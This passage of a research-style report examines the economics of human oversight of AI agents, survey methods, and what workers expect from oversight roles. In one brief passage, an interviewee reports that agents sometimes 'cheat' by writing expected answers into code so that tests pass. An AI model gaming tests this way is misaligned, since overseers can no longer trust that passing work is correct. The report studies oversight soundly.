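There is much less evidence that organisations keep people because customers or employees want them there. None of the practitioners TechTarget interviewed gave customers' wishes as a reason. Catalini and colleagues predict that people will pay extra for work labelled "human-made" or "human-approved", because a trustworthy label is hard to fake, but they don't measure what anyone pays today.

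Some workers have reasons of their own to stay involved. The developer who insists on reading every line that goes into an existing product, for example, learns how the code works even when the agent has made no mistake. The simple formula leaves out this benefit, and a company that removes the review to save $4 may not notice the lost knowledge until someone has to repair the product.

Organisations also keep people in these roles partly out of habit. Kazmier said Banyan first has its agents copy the processes its employees already follow, then refines them once the company is comfortable with the results. A person may keep approving a step in an agent's process only because a person approved it before there was an agent.

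### What economic models predict as AI improves

The p × d × L formula covers one decision at one company. It can't predict how many overseers an economy will need when agents do far more work, or what those overseers will earn. Economists have built several models relevant to these questions, and the models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about which work people will still do.

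**Checking as the scarce input.** Catalini and colleagues assume that the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. They write the cost of checking as

wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn whether a result is right. It can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, or years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often judge a result before the outcome is known. A company can afford to check a task if this cost is below its checking budget, which corresponds roughly to p × d × L.

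As computing power grows, agents in this model become cheap enough to do almost every task, but the share that people can afford to check stays limited. Checking becomes the bottleneck, and good checkers become expensive. Companies respond by checking samples and using automated tests. The model therefore implies that overseers see a shrinking share of the work, though it doesn't directly imply that there will be fewer of them.

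The number of capable overseers can still fall, because people gain experience by doing routine work that AI agents are taking over. In the model, the long-run level of experience equals total hours of routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If routine work drops from 30 hours a week to 5, and simulated practice stays at 5, experience falls from 35 units to 10. At the same wage, checking then costs three and a half times as much. Industry analyst Fern Halper told TechTarget about a similar problem in call centres, where AI agents take over junior staff's work and pass on the difficult cases, but the juniors no longer learn the processes they need to resolve them.

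Two of the model's assumptions are open to doubt. First, it counts agents' work as productive only if people could afford to check it. That seems too strict for the invoice agent, whose payments are 99.5% correct whether or not anyone checks them. The argument is more convincing for expensive mistakes that take years to surface. Second, Catalini and colleagues assume that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots. How much they share is an empirical question. If the second system's mistakes are mostly different from the first's, companies can replace many human checkers with it, and checking stops being the bottleneck.

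In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb consider jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. When a machine takes over one task in such a job, the worker can spend more time on the rest.

Suppose a bookkeeper has eight hours to prepare accounts and check them. The quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by eight, and output is the product of the two qualities. Splitting the day evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If software prepares the accounts at quality 0.5, the bookkeeper can check them all day, and output doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even though the software prepares accounts no better than the bookkeeper did in half a day. If the company then automates the checking at quality 0.5 as well, output falls back to 0.25. The checking software would have to be perfect to match the bookkeeper, though the company might accept something worse to save a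 salary.

Under partial automation, labour income can rise, and the person doing the last human task may be worth more than before. But fewer people may do that task, since a company that needs no more accounts than it did last year may need half as many bookkeepers. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may have to automate several tasks together to benefit at all. An overseer's job could therefore look secure through years of gradual improvement and then disappear along with the tasks around it.

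*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, do it with AI's help, or leave it to AI as part of a chain of consecutive automated steps. The paper shows that giving each step to the person or AI that does it relatively best can be a mistake. A plausible reason is that a person in the middle of a chain has to receive the work, understand it and hand it back.

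If the earlier invoice numbers apply to a chain of five steps, each with a 2% chance of error, reviewing every step costs $20 and saves $30. A single review at the end costs $4 and saves about $29, because the chance of at least one error is about 9.6%. The company should therefore drop four of the five reviews, even though the agent hasn't improved. This assumes that errors are as easy to catch at the end as when they happen, which isn't true if the third step is a payment.

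*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models companies in which less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". An autonomous AI can take either position, while a non-autonomous AI can only advise people.

Fairly basic autonomous AI takes over routine work and pushes people towards handling exceptions, so more of them become something like overseers. When the AI is advanced, people move back to routine work and use it for help with the hard problems. Fewer people are then overseers, because the AI has more knowledge than they do. The developer who shipped code in a language they had not known a month earlier may already be close to this situation.

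Ide and Talamàs find that autonomous AI produces more in total but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable. A law that keeps AI in an advisory role would therefore reduce output somewhat and change who benefits.

The number of people needed to handle exceptions depends on how many there are. If an agent handles 1,000 claims a day and can't settle 5% of them, and each of those takes a clerk ten minutes, the exceptions take a little over eight hours, or about one full-time job. At 1%, they take an hour and forty minutes, and the organisation would need five times as many claims to keep the clerk busy full time.

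*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the stage at which machines do almost everything. In the model, total labour income and the number of jobs that people still hold shrink at the same rate, so average pay per remaining job doesn't have to collapse and may even rise. If both fell by 90%, for instance, the remaining tenth of workers would earn as much on average as before. If some of those last jobs are oversight jobs, overseers could be highly paid even if there were very few of them.

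## How do researchers find out what people expect?

Researchers have to ask overseers what they think will happen to them, because economic models can estimate how many overseers a company will need but not what those overseers expect. Some researchers interview a few people at length and others send short questionnaires to thousands, and the choice of method affects the expectations people report.

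### Interviews and coding

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a prepared list of topics but can follow up on anything the participant says. If a nurse says she expects less paperwork, the interviewer can ask which paperwork, and who will check it instead. This helps researchers uncover habits and reasons that nobody had thought to put on a questionnaire.

The researchers then code the transcripts, which means attaching a short label to each relevant passage, such as "approves by default", and sorting the labels into themes. Many teams keep interviewing until new interviews produce no new labels, a point called saturation. Salerno and colleagues found few new labels after their twelfth interview and none in the last two of their 18.

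Saturation suggests that the list of codes is fairly complete for people like those already interviewed, but it can easily miss a less common habit. Suppose 10% of practitioners have a certain habit. Each interviewee then has a 90% chance of not having it, and the chance that all 18 lack it is

0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15

So 18 interviews would miss the habit 15% of the time, even if the interviewees were chosen at random and mentioned everything they do. If only half the people with the habit think to mention it, the interviews would miss it about 40% of the time. Later surveys can have the same gap when researchers write the answer options from their interview codes, as Salerno and colleagues and many others have done.

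Two people can also code the same passage differently, so researchers often have a second person code some of the text and measure how well the two agree. The percentage of matching codes can mislead because coders sometimes match by chance. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) had two coders rate interview answers from 1 to 5 and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When rating how specific the answers were, the coders matched exactly 53% of the time, and alpha was 0.65, just under the 0.667 conventionally required for even tentative conclusions. When rating whether answers were on topic, they matched 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37. Almost every answer received a 5, so the coders would have matched most of the time by chance.

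Some researchers reject this check on principle because, in reflexive thematic analysis, the coder's own experience is part of the interpretation. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), one practising software engineer coded every response, kept notes on how that background might affect the reading, and looked for counterexamples. An insider may notice things an outsider would miss, but readers can't tell whether another engineer would have found the same themes.

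### One-off surveys

Surveys can estimate how common an expectation is, which a handful of interviews can't. For a random sample of 115 people, the size of Salerno and colleagues' survey, the margin of error for a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 115) ≈ 0.09

The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true figure in about 95% of random samples. If half of the 115 respondents expect a change, the true share is probably between 41% and 59%. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and the same formula gives that survey a margin of less than one percentage point.

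The formula covers only the luck of the draw, and can't correct for asking the wrong mix of people. Suppose 50% of computing workers and 30% of everyone else expect AI to change their jobs. A survey in which computing workers make up 30% of respondents gives

0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 30% = 36%

In a workforce where 4% of people work in computing, the true figure is

0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 30% ≈ 31%

Recruiting ten times as many people through the same channels would give the same wrong figure, 36%, with a smaller margin of error. Pollsters can correct for having too many computing workers in a sample by weighting, which means counting each one's answer for less. But weighting won't help if the computing workers who respond are unusually keen on AI.

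A better remedy is to choose whom to invite instead of relying on volunteers. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the polling company Ipsos to survey 2,021 Americans from a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses. Readers still have to check which people a percentage describes. For example, Epoch AI's finding that half used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks applies only to employed people who had used AI in the past week.

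Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) surveyed 20,000 workers and screened out anyone who never used generative AI at work, so it can't show what those people expect. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) surveyed 1,000 desk workers in each of 31 countries and pooled the answers, which means Singapore counts as much as India in the "global" average.

Survey answers can also be more optimistic than interview answers. Almost half of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described partial or no understanding of how their agents behave, while 73% of survey respondents reported full understanding. The samples differ, but a survey also has no interviewer to ask follow-up questions, such as what an agent does with the respondent's files.

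### Asking again, and asking differently

If two surveys a year apart give different results, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. A panel avoids this problem by asking the same people twice. Vella and Blincoe surveyed software engineers twice, six months apart. Of the 158 who took part in the first round, 95 completed the second. Those who stayed resembled those who dropped out in experience, role, country and other characteristics, but some may still have left because they had lost interest in AI.

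Panels can also show changes in individual answers that the average obscures. On one of Vella and Blincoe's questions, the average rose by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, although 40% of the engineers gave a higher answer than before and 23% a lower one. However, someone who chooses the lowest answer, "much less", in the first round can't report a further fall in the second.

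Researchers could also make more use of panels to check whether people's expectations come true. They could ask people this year whether they will be supervising AI agents next year, then ask the same people a year later whether they are.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different wording or information, so any systematic difference in their answers comes from what the researchers changed. For instance, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human-like terms changes people's views, including on whether it will replace workers. Experiments like this are good at measuring how easily opinions change, but they can't show which wording brings out the truer opinion.

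### Linking answers to usage logs

Usage logs show what people do with an AI system but not what they expect, so AI companies have begun to combine logs with what people say they expect. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares interviews with users of the company's Claude models to company records of the tasks people use Claude for.

The link is weaker than it sounds because the usage figure describes a respondent's occupation, not what that person did with Claude. Claude also had to infer the occupation, often from an answer about the last thing the person had used a chatbot for. One landscaper, for example, mentioned building a music app and could easily have been put in the wrong category. Anthropic acknowledges that these inferences may be wrong, and that it heard only from people with personal accounts who chose to respond.

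Linking answers to each person's own logs would be more precise but would require consent, and people who hide their AI use at work seem the least likely to give it.

### Interviews run and coded by AI

In an AI-run interview, a language model asks the questions, reads each reply and writes a follow-up. A model can also code the transcripts. This allows interviews at a scale that human teams could hardly manage. Anthropic first tested its interviewing tool on 1,250 professionals and then interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. In April 2026 it began a monthly survey with the same tool, partly to learn how people expect AI to affect the economy.

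Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a text-chat interview with either a person or a small AI model. The median interview took about 28 minutes in both groups, but the AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected 65% more text. Students' answers were about as specific with either interviewer, though the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, compared with none of the 21 interviewed by a person.

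The result is probably weak evidence of how well or how badly the method can work. The AI model was far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The human interviewers were trained but not experts, and they worked through a chat window, which made it hard to build trust. In four interviews on the first day, the AI repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages, and the researchers discarded those interviews.

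Using AI to code interview transcripts is riskier than using it to conduct the interviews, because a single model's habits affect every transcript. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* gives average productivity as 5.1 out of 7, on a scale where 2 means no change and 3 to 7 are degrees of improvement. Most readers would assume that 4 means no change. Anthropic spread the scale out because almost everyone scored 6 or 7 on a conventional one. 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of their productivity.

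*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that chatbots coded survey answers moderately well during the conversation but assigned slightly too many codes, because respondents tend to agree with the chatbot. Respondents gave more detailed answers than in an ordinary web survey but liked the experience slightly less.

In Anthropic's project, Claude interviewed its own users and then coded what they said, so a misunderstanding in the interview could easily carry over into the coding. People could check for this with little effort by independently coding a random sample of the transcripts.

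### How wording changes the answer

Microsoft's 2025 survey asked people what they could see "becoming part of your job scope or your team's scope" within five years. From the options, 36% of leaders and 21% of other employees selected managing agents. Microsoft reported these as the shares who "expect to manage agents in their jobs", in a chapter headed "Every employee becomes an agent boss".

The report changed that wording in three ways. "Could see" became "expect", though a person can imagine a change without thinking it likely. "Your job or your team's" became "their jobs", though some respondents may have had a colleague in mind. The chapter heading applied to everyone an answer that about four in five employees hadn't selected. Microsoft also reported that 82% of leaders were "confident" they would use agents to expand their workforce, a figure that included leaders with only medium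 confidence.

News headlines can distort results too. In a Harris Poll survey for INTOO, a career services firm, one in four US employees said they would be uncomfortable telling colleagues that they had used AI for a task. NewsGhana reported this under the headline *Quarter Of US Workers Hide AI Use At Work*, though someone can feel uncomfortable and still tell people.

Survey answers can depend on whether the question is about people's own jobs or jobs in general. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Either figure could be reported as what Americans expect.

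People's answers can depend on the period a question covers. If a worker thinks there is a 7% chance each year that AI will take over their job, the chance over ten years is about 52%. The same person could honestly answer "unlikely" to a question about next year and "likely" to one about the next decade.

A translator may expect AI to take over most of her first drafts and still expect to have a job, checking twice as many texts. Anthropic used a single "job threat" category for people who said AI was replacing or substantially reducing their role, or would soon do so. The figure for that category therefore doesn't separate people who expect to lose their jobs from people who expect to keep them with a reduced role.

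Vella and Blincoe deliberately left "productivity" undefined so that engineers would apply their own understanding. This works for learning how people feel about their work, but it makes their answers hard to compare. "Human oversight" is even vaguer. Two managers may both expect "more oversight" when one pictures reading every output and the other pictures an annual audit. It would be more useful to ask people how many hours a week they expect to spend approving or checking what an agent has done.

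Survey results can vary a lot when the questions are about losing work to AI. Job loss was the concern employees named most often in a 2026 survey by the workforce analytics company Visier, covered in TechRadar's *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses*.

| Source | What counted as worry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Fearing that AI will take one's job | 43% of desk workers in 31 countries |
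| INTOO and Harris Poll, in NewsGhana | Fearing that AI could replace one's role within two years | 34% of US employees |
| Visier, in TechRadar | Identifying job loss as a concern | 24% of employees |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Voicing concern about economic displacement in an open-ended interview | About 20% of Claude users |

The surveys also reached different people, so wording can't explain the whole range. But people who worry about their jobs may not mention it in a conversation about something else, so Anthropic's open-ended method would probably give a lower figure than a direct question, even with the same respondents.

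### Why people misjudge or misreport the future

Surveys that ask people what they would do can mislead because respondents don't have to act on their answers. When John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experiments in 2001, they found that people overstated what they would pay for something by a factor of about three when they didn't have to hand over the money. A manager who says she would keep a person checking every payment may likewise overstate her willingness to pay that person's wages.

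People also tend to expect what they hope for. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found in 1983 that for every American voter who expected their preferred candidate to lose, about four expected them to win, though part of the reason may be that voters mostly talk to people who agree with them. Wishful thinking can also affect how people judge finished work. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

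Survey respondents may favor answers that make them look good. In Microsoft's 2026 survey, 86% of AI users said they treat AI output as a starting point and "stay responsible for the thinking", but few people would want to say the opposite. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) describes related habits, such as agreeing with whatever a question states, settling for a good-enough answer, and giving researchers what they seem to want.

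One way to measure this bias is to ask people about others. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but students estimated that 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago. In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and fear of seeming incompetent. Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, according to KQED, so the true figure is probably between the two. More elaborate methods of getting honest answers can backfire by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*.

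Workers have practical reasons to hide their AI use. A survey by the software company Ivanti found that nearly a third kept it secret from their employer, mainly to keep an advantage over colleagues (36%) or because they feared losing their job (30%), Fortune (2025) reported. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found experimentally that workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them using it, even though this made their work worse. Hidden use also makes managers' forecasts less accurate, because managers start from a wrong estimate of how much of their team's work AI already does.

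Pressure can also lead people to overstate their AI use. In Visier's survey, 48% of employees admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or managers. In a JobAssist survey, 34% had held back negative feedback about AI because their leaders encouraged its use, according to TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*. Imas agreed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that the setting matters. So a survey may understate AI use in a classroom that discourages it and overstate it in an office that rewards it.

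Sponsors often have a stake in the answer. Microsoft and Anthropic sell AI agents, while INTOO sells help to people who lose their jobs, so it may benefit from worry. This doesn't mean their data are false. Their influence is easier to see in whom they survey and how they phrase the results, as with Microsoft's "agent boss". Figures from different sponsors can also differ widely. Ivanti's figure was "nearly a third", while a survey by the software company Laserfiche found that 49% of Americans hide their AI use at work, according to Security Magazine's *49% of Americans Hide AI Use from Employers* (2025). Without both questionnaires, it is hard to know whether the gap comes from differences in people, samples or wording.

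### Reading a headline

Anyone who sees a headline such as "most workers expect to supervise AI" can check it with these questions:

1. What exactly did the survey ask? "Expect" may stand for "could imagine".
2. Whose job was it about: the respondent's, their team's, or jobs in general?
3. By when? An answer about the next ten years says little about next year.
4. What did "supervise" mean? It could cover reading every output or glancing at a dashboard once a week.
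5. Who are the "workers"? They may be only people with desk jobs, or only people who already use AI.
6. How did they get into the sample? If they volunteered, the margin of error is not much help.
7. Is "most" safely above half? With 115 respondents, 53% could easily be a minority in reality.
8. Would an honest answer embarrass them, or worry them if their employer saw it?
9. Who paid for the survey, and what do they sell?
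10. Has anyone gone back to the same people to see whether it happened?

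## How do practitioners expect their oversight roles to change?

Practitioners most often expect to move from approving each step an AI system takes ("in the loop") to monitoring its work and intervening when something looks wrong ("on the loop"). Few have made this change yet, and practitioners disagree about what the job will involve afterward.

### From approving to watching

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior engineers and technical managers in March and April 2026. The interviewees worked in fields such as telecoms, cars, defence, energy, banking and government.

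The researchers describe oversight on a five-level scale. At level 1, people accept the AI's output without systematic review, and at level 2 they step in after a problem comes to light. Level 3 is human in the loop and level 4 is human on the loop. At level 5, people only set the aims, limits and rules for exceptions. Level 3 was the default everywhere. Interviewees widely expected level 4, but it was still rare, and nobody described an organisation working at level 5.

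An engineering consultant who works on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies gave the most explicit account of how human oversight would decrease. He wants people in the loop at the start, and would "incrementally release the human" as a company trains the system and gains confidence in it. He saw one team hurry to extend a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle strayed off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not the autonomy. On this view, confidence in one function doesn't carry over to the next, so people must stay in the loop until each function has been tested.

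How fast people gain confidence also depends on how soon they learn whether the AI was right, and on how rare failures must be. A developer of airline crew-planning software sees the most value in AI during real-time recovery, when results arrive in seconds, and the least in monthly planning, when they take weeks. A software architect for driver-assistance systems aims for one failure per 100 million hours, and a fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than a year to cover that many hours once. He thinks the industry can't yet show that such systems are trustworthy, but he too expects AI to take over much of the routine checking and leave people to define the product.

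In defence, an architect of surveillance systems said that human oversight remains because national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, rather than for technical reasons. He also expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict, so his forecast depends more on politics than on engineering. A retail bank in the study also requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems, but this is the bank's own policy, which its managers can change.

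Bosch and colleagues looked for experienced people in key positions, partly through their own professional networks. The consultant who talks about releasing the human is referring to operators, but the researchers interviewed none. They also extrapolated the upper levels of their scale from what interviewees said ought to happen. The interviews are therefore good evidence that senior engineers hold this expectation, but much weaker evidence that it will come true.

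### How much involvement workers think AI needs

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. After a short spoken interview about their job, workers rated only tasks they knew from their own occupation. Separately, 52 AI researchers and developers rated what AI could do on the same tasks at the time.

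Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and colleagues designed to describe how much a person contributes to a task:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to succeed.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

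The scale does not measure who has the authority to approve work. An agent might draft a standard contract with hardly any help, which would be H2, even if the company requires a lawyer to sign the contract before anyone sends it.

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks, compared with about 20% if both had picked at random. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks and a lower one on the remaining quarter. Workers chose H3 most often, and it was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

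Shao and colleagues describe the ratings as the level of involvement workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which sounds more like a judgement about the task. A worker may think that AI could do a task alone and still want to do it themselves. The researchers asked separately how much workers wanted an AI to do a task for them completely, and workers leaned towards yes on 46.1% of tasks. Workers gave freeing up time for more valuable work as a reason in 69% of the favourable answers.

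Opinions varied a lot by occupation. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Workers in arts, design and media leaned towards automating only 17.1% of tasks. The experts thought H1 fitted most tasks in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. They mostly chose H4 for IT project managers, and chose H5 only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers.

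The experts' ratings deserve less weight than the workers'. The experts agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51), and they were judging the AI of early 2025. Their rating for mathematicians in particular now looks outdated.

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), using an almost identical question about collaboration. Their 45 scenarios covered everyday life as well as work. Respondents were keener to delegate communication and travel than professional tasks or tasks involving their physical or mental health.

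Respondents who accepted some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In 48% of the answers they wanted it to carry out the task itself, and in 66% to help or work alongside them (an answer could count as both). In only 8.8% did they explicitly keep review, approval or the final say for themselves. That figure is probably a minimum, since the question didn't mention oversight and many people may take it for granted that they can overrule their own software. Still, such a low figure suggests that checking an AI isn't the first thing people think of when they imagine using one.

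Workers who hand over a task to AI can also lose something they enjoy. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US workers about 171 tasks. Workers associated creativity, happiness and freedom more with the tasks most exposed to AI than with less exposed ones. The researchers estimated exposure from patents, which indicate what companies might automate rather than what they have automated. If the estimate is right, many people would move from doing the parts of their job they like to checking an AI's work on those parts.

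*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies the Human Agency Scale to 250,000 conversations with AI, which are evidence of what people do, not of what they expect. None of these later studies followed up with the workers Shao and colleagues surveyed.

### What IT, service and healthcare workers expect of the job

People who expect to stay involved may still expect their jobs to get worse. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people, eight each from IT, service work and healthcare, about how AI would affect the decency and meaningfulness of their work. *Decency* covers basic conditions such as hours, pay and job security, while *meaningfulness* covers aspects such as autonomy, challenge, recognition and social standing.

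The IT workers were the most hopeful. Five of the eight expected shorter hours, seven expected to keep control over how they work, and all eight thought companies would respond to better tools by setting harder problems. One reasoned that people will keep making the critical decisions because the law can't punish an AI and somebody has to be accountable.

The healthcare workers, all doctors, also mostly expected easier hours, but half thought they would lose some autonomy to an AI that made decisions for them. Half expected less credit. One said that doctors earn respect by remembering small details about a patient that their colleagues missed, and that nobody will stand out once an AI reminds every doctor of them. Another thought that if AI both diagnosed and prescribed, "there is no place for me".

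The eight service workers were mostly waiting staff, plus a cook and a bartender. Six expected their hours to stay the same because these depend on when customers come. One thought hours could get longer because an AI's mishaps would be bigger than a person's. Five expected to talk less with colleagues because they would have fewer of them. All eight thought their social standing would rise once people knew they could work with AI.

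The researchers report that IT and healthcare workers expected their social image to decline, although five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight doctors expected no change. The researchers reported a decline because their coding rule counted a group as "worse" when its members were divided between "no change" and "worse".

The interviews also date from January to April 2024, when few people had worked with an agent. Participants could imagine any AI they liked, including robots. Most of the IT and service workers lived in Europe and most of the doctors in Asia, so some of the differences between occupations may be due to country. A more recent survey of US adults, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), found widespread fear that AI will take the meaning out of work, but it did not focus on these occupations.

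### Rival expectations

People who agree that they will approve fewer actions still disagree about what they will do instead. *Will Agents Replace Us?* (Balic, 2025) surveyed 130 people, mostly around an online event on AI and programming in spring 2025. Of these, 44% expected programmers to supervise and review code written by machines, 41% expected them to concentrate on high-level design, and 2% expected them to become completely obsolete. The only other option was "no opinion". Someone who expected half of all programmers to lose their jobs had no suitable answer, so the 2% is a poor measure of how many respondents expected job losses.

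Some experts expect people to become **specifiers and verifiers** because they consider human review of AI-written code an unreliable safeguard. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two roundtables in Singapore and New York, each with 30 to 40 experts from universities and companies. Participants had noticed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code after little scrutiny. They would have engineers write an executable specification, a statement of what the software must do that a computer can check, before any agent writes the code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) predicts that testers will define in advance what makes software testable, and that security staff will write the rules agents must follow instead of acting as gatekeepers.

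One difficulty is that agents can also write specifications. Roundtable participants expected agents to draft them from documents and existing code, leaving the engineer to judge whether the draft captures what the user wants. The engineer would still be reviewing an agent's work, but the text would be much shorter. A specification also covers only what its writer thought to include. If the refund shop required a photograph with every claim, an agent following that rule would still pay forty claims that used the same photograph.

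A second group expects people to become **managers of many agents**. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* cites a forecast by Amalfitano and colleagues that by 2030 the best developers will be those who coordinate a fleet of agents most effectively, and that companies will judge them by how many agents they coordinate rather than how many lines of code they write. Non-programmers have similar ideas. In Anthropic's (2025) interviews with professionals, 48% had considered, though not necessarily expected, moving into a position focused on managing and overseeing AI. One communications professional expected to end up "prompting, overseeing, training and quality-controlling the models".

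The number of agents one person can manage depends on how much attention each agent needs. An engineer who must give every agent six minutes an hour can run at most ten, with no time for other work, and running twenty would mean cutting that to three minutes each. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) warns that supervising many agents at once increases the amount of review. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) expects engineers to design and monitor the process in which agents work, rather than become mere managers of agents. This difference affects how many agents one person can run, because a designer changes the process so that agents no longer need to ask questions that a manager would have to answer.

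Executives forecast fewer digital assistants than the idea of a fleet suggests. Business Today's *Why KPMG thinks future jobs will evolve in the age of AI* reports on a survey of 2,500 technology executives by the consultancy KPMG. Respondents expected digital assistants to make up 36% of core technology teams within two years and permanent employees about 43%. That is fewer than one assistant per permanent employee, although executives may count assistants differently.

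The most pessimistic forecast for people who keep their jobs is that they will become exception handlers. In destinationCRM's *Bots Get Agency, You Get Monitored*, the industry analyst Ian Jacobs predicts that customer service staff will become a "human exception queue". AI would take the simple requests that give the day some rhythm, leaving people with the conflicts, escalations and strange cases. Software would also prompt them, score their calls and track customers' moods, leaving less room for their own judgement.

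Suppose a clerk spends five hours a day on calls, taking 30 easy ones that last five minutes each and 10 hard ones that last 15 minutes each. If AI takes all the easy calls and the employer still fills the five hours, the clerk handles 20 hard calls a day, twice as many as before.

Jacobs offers no data in his opinion column, but a study by Waardenburg, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, partly supports him. When an organisation automated its simple customer service tasks, employees found more meaning in the emotional support they gave, but they missed the easy tasks that had given them a rest. Whether the job gets worse therefore seems to depend on whether employers give each person fewer cases as the cases get harder.

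Others expect a person to remain the **accountable signatory**, even when AI does the work. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) compares three forecasts for 2035: AI works as a co-pilot, AI drafts reports that the radiologist validates, or AI reads routine scans autonomously while people audit the results. In all three, the radiologist remains the accountable clinical authority. The roundtable participants similarly expected programmers to be liable for code that agents write.

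Those participants also observed that developers barely read such code. If both expectations hold, a person would take the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching. A signatory needs either time to check the work or good evidence that someone or something else has checked it.

Finally, some expect that companies **won't need people for routine checks**. At least one company in Bosch and colleagues' study already has language models review code that other language models wrote. A telecoms architect in the study accepts this only if separate AI systems produce the code and its safeguards, because a system that writes its own tests will check what it built rather than what it should have built. Another interviewee warned that agents sometimes "cheat" by writing the expected answers into the code so that it passes. Those who would hand over routine checks assume that a second AI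 system will catch this at least as often as a tired reviewer would.

### What people want and what they predict

Many of these expectations mix forecasts with wishes. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that studies of workers' preferences mainly show what workers want AI to do, while employers decide what happens after deployment. It describes workshops by Woodruff and colleagues in which 54 knowledge workers often expected AI to do menial work under human review. This was probably a hope as well as a prediction, since the same workers worried about losing skills.

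*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about letting AI prescribe drugs without a clinician's sign-off. Support was very low for every category of drug, though 86% of the respondents used AI at work. Because the survey measured what clinicians want, it is much better evidence of the resistance a hospital would meet than of what hospitals will do in ten years. Clinicians have a professional interest, as well as a medical one, in keeping the sign-off.

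People sometimes give up control they say they want to keep. All 125 creative professionals in Anthropic's interviews wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that the AI had made some of the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. Among Balic's respondents, 73% wanted humans to have the final say, but 38% would give up some control for a large gain in efficiency, so at least 11% held both views.

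| Work | What people predict | By when | What people say they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing specifications, coordinating agents, reading less code | 2030, or within ten years | Humans have the final say (73% in Balic's survey) |
| Energy (underwater vehicles) | People released one function at a time | No date | People in the loop at the start |
| Defence surveillance | A human stays responsible for lethal decisions until the law changes | Possibly soon, in a war | Systems that behave predictably |
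| Radiology | AI reads routine scans with far more autonomy; the radiologist stays accountable | 2035 | No comparable survey |
| Prescribing | No comparable forecast | – | A clinician signs off |
| Customer service | Harder cases and closer monitoring | Already starting, according to Jacobs | No comparable survey |
| Restaurants | AI shares the serving and ordering; staff still deal with guests | No date | Human colleagues to talk to |

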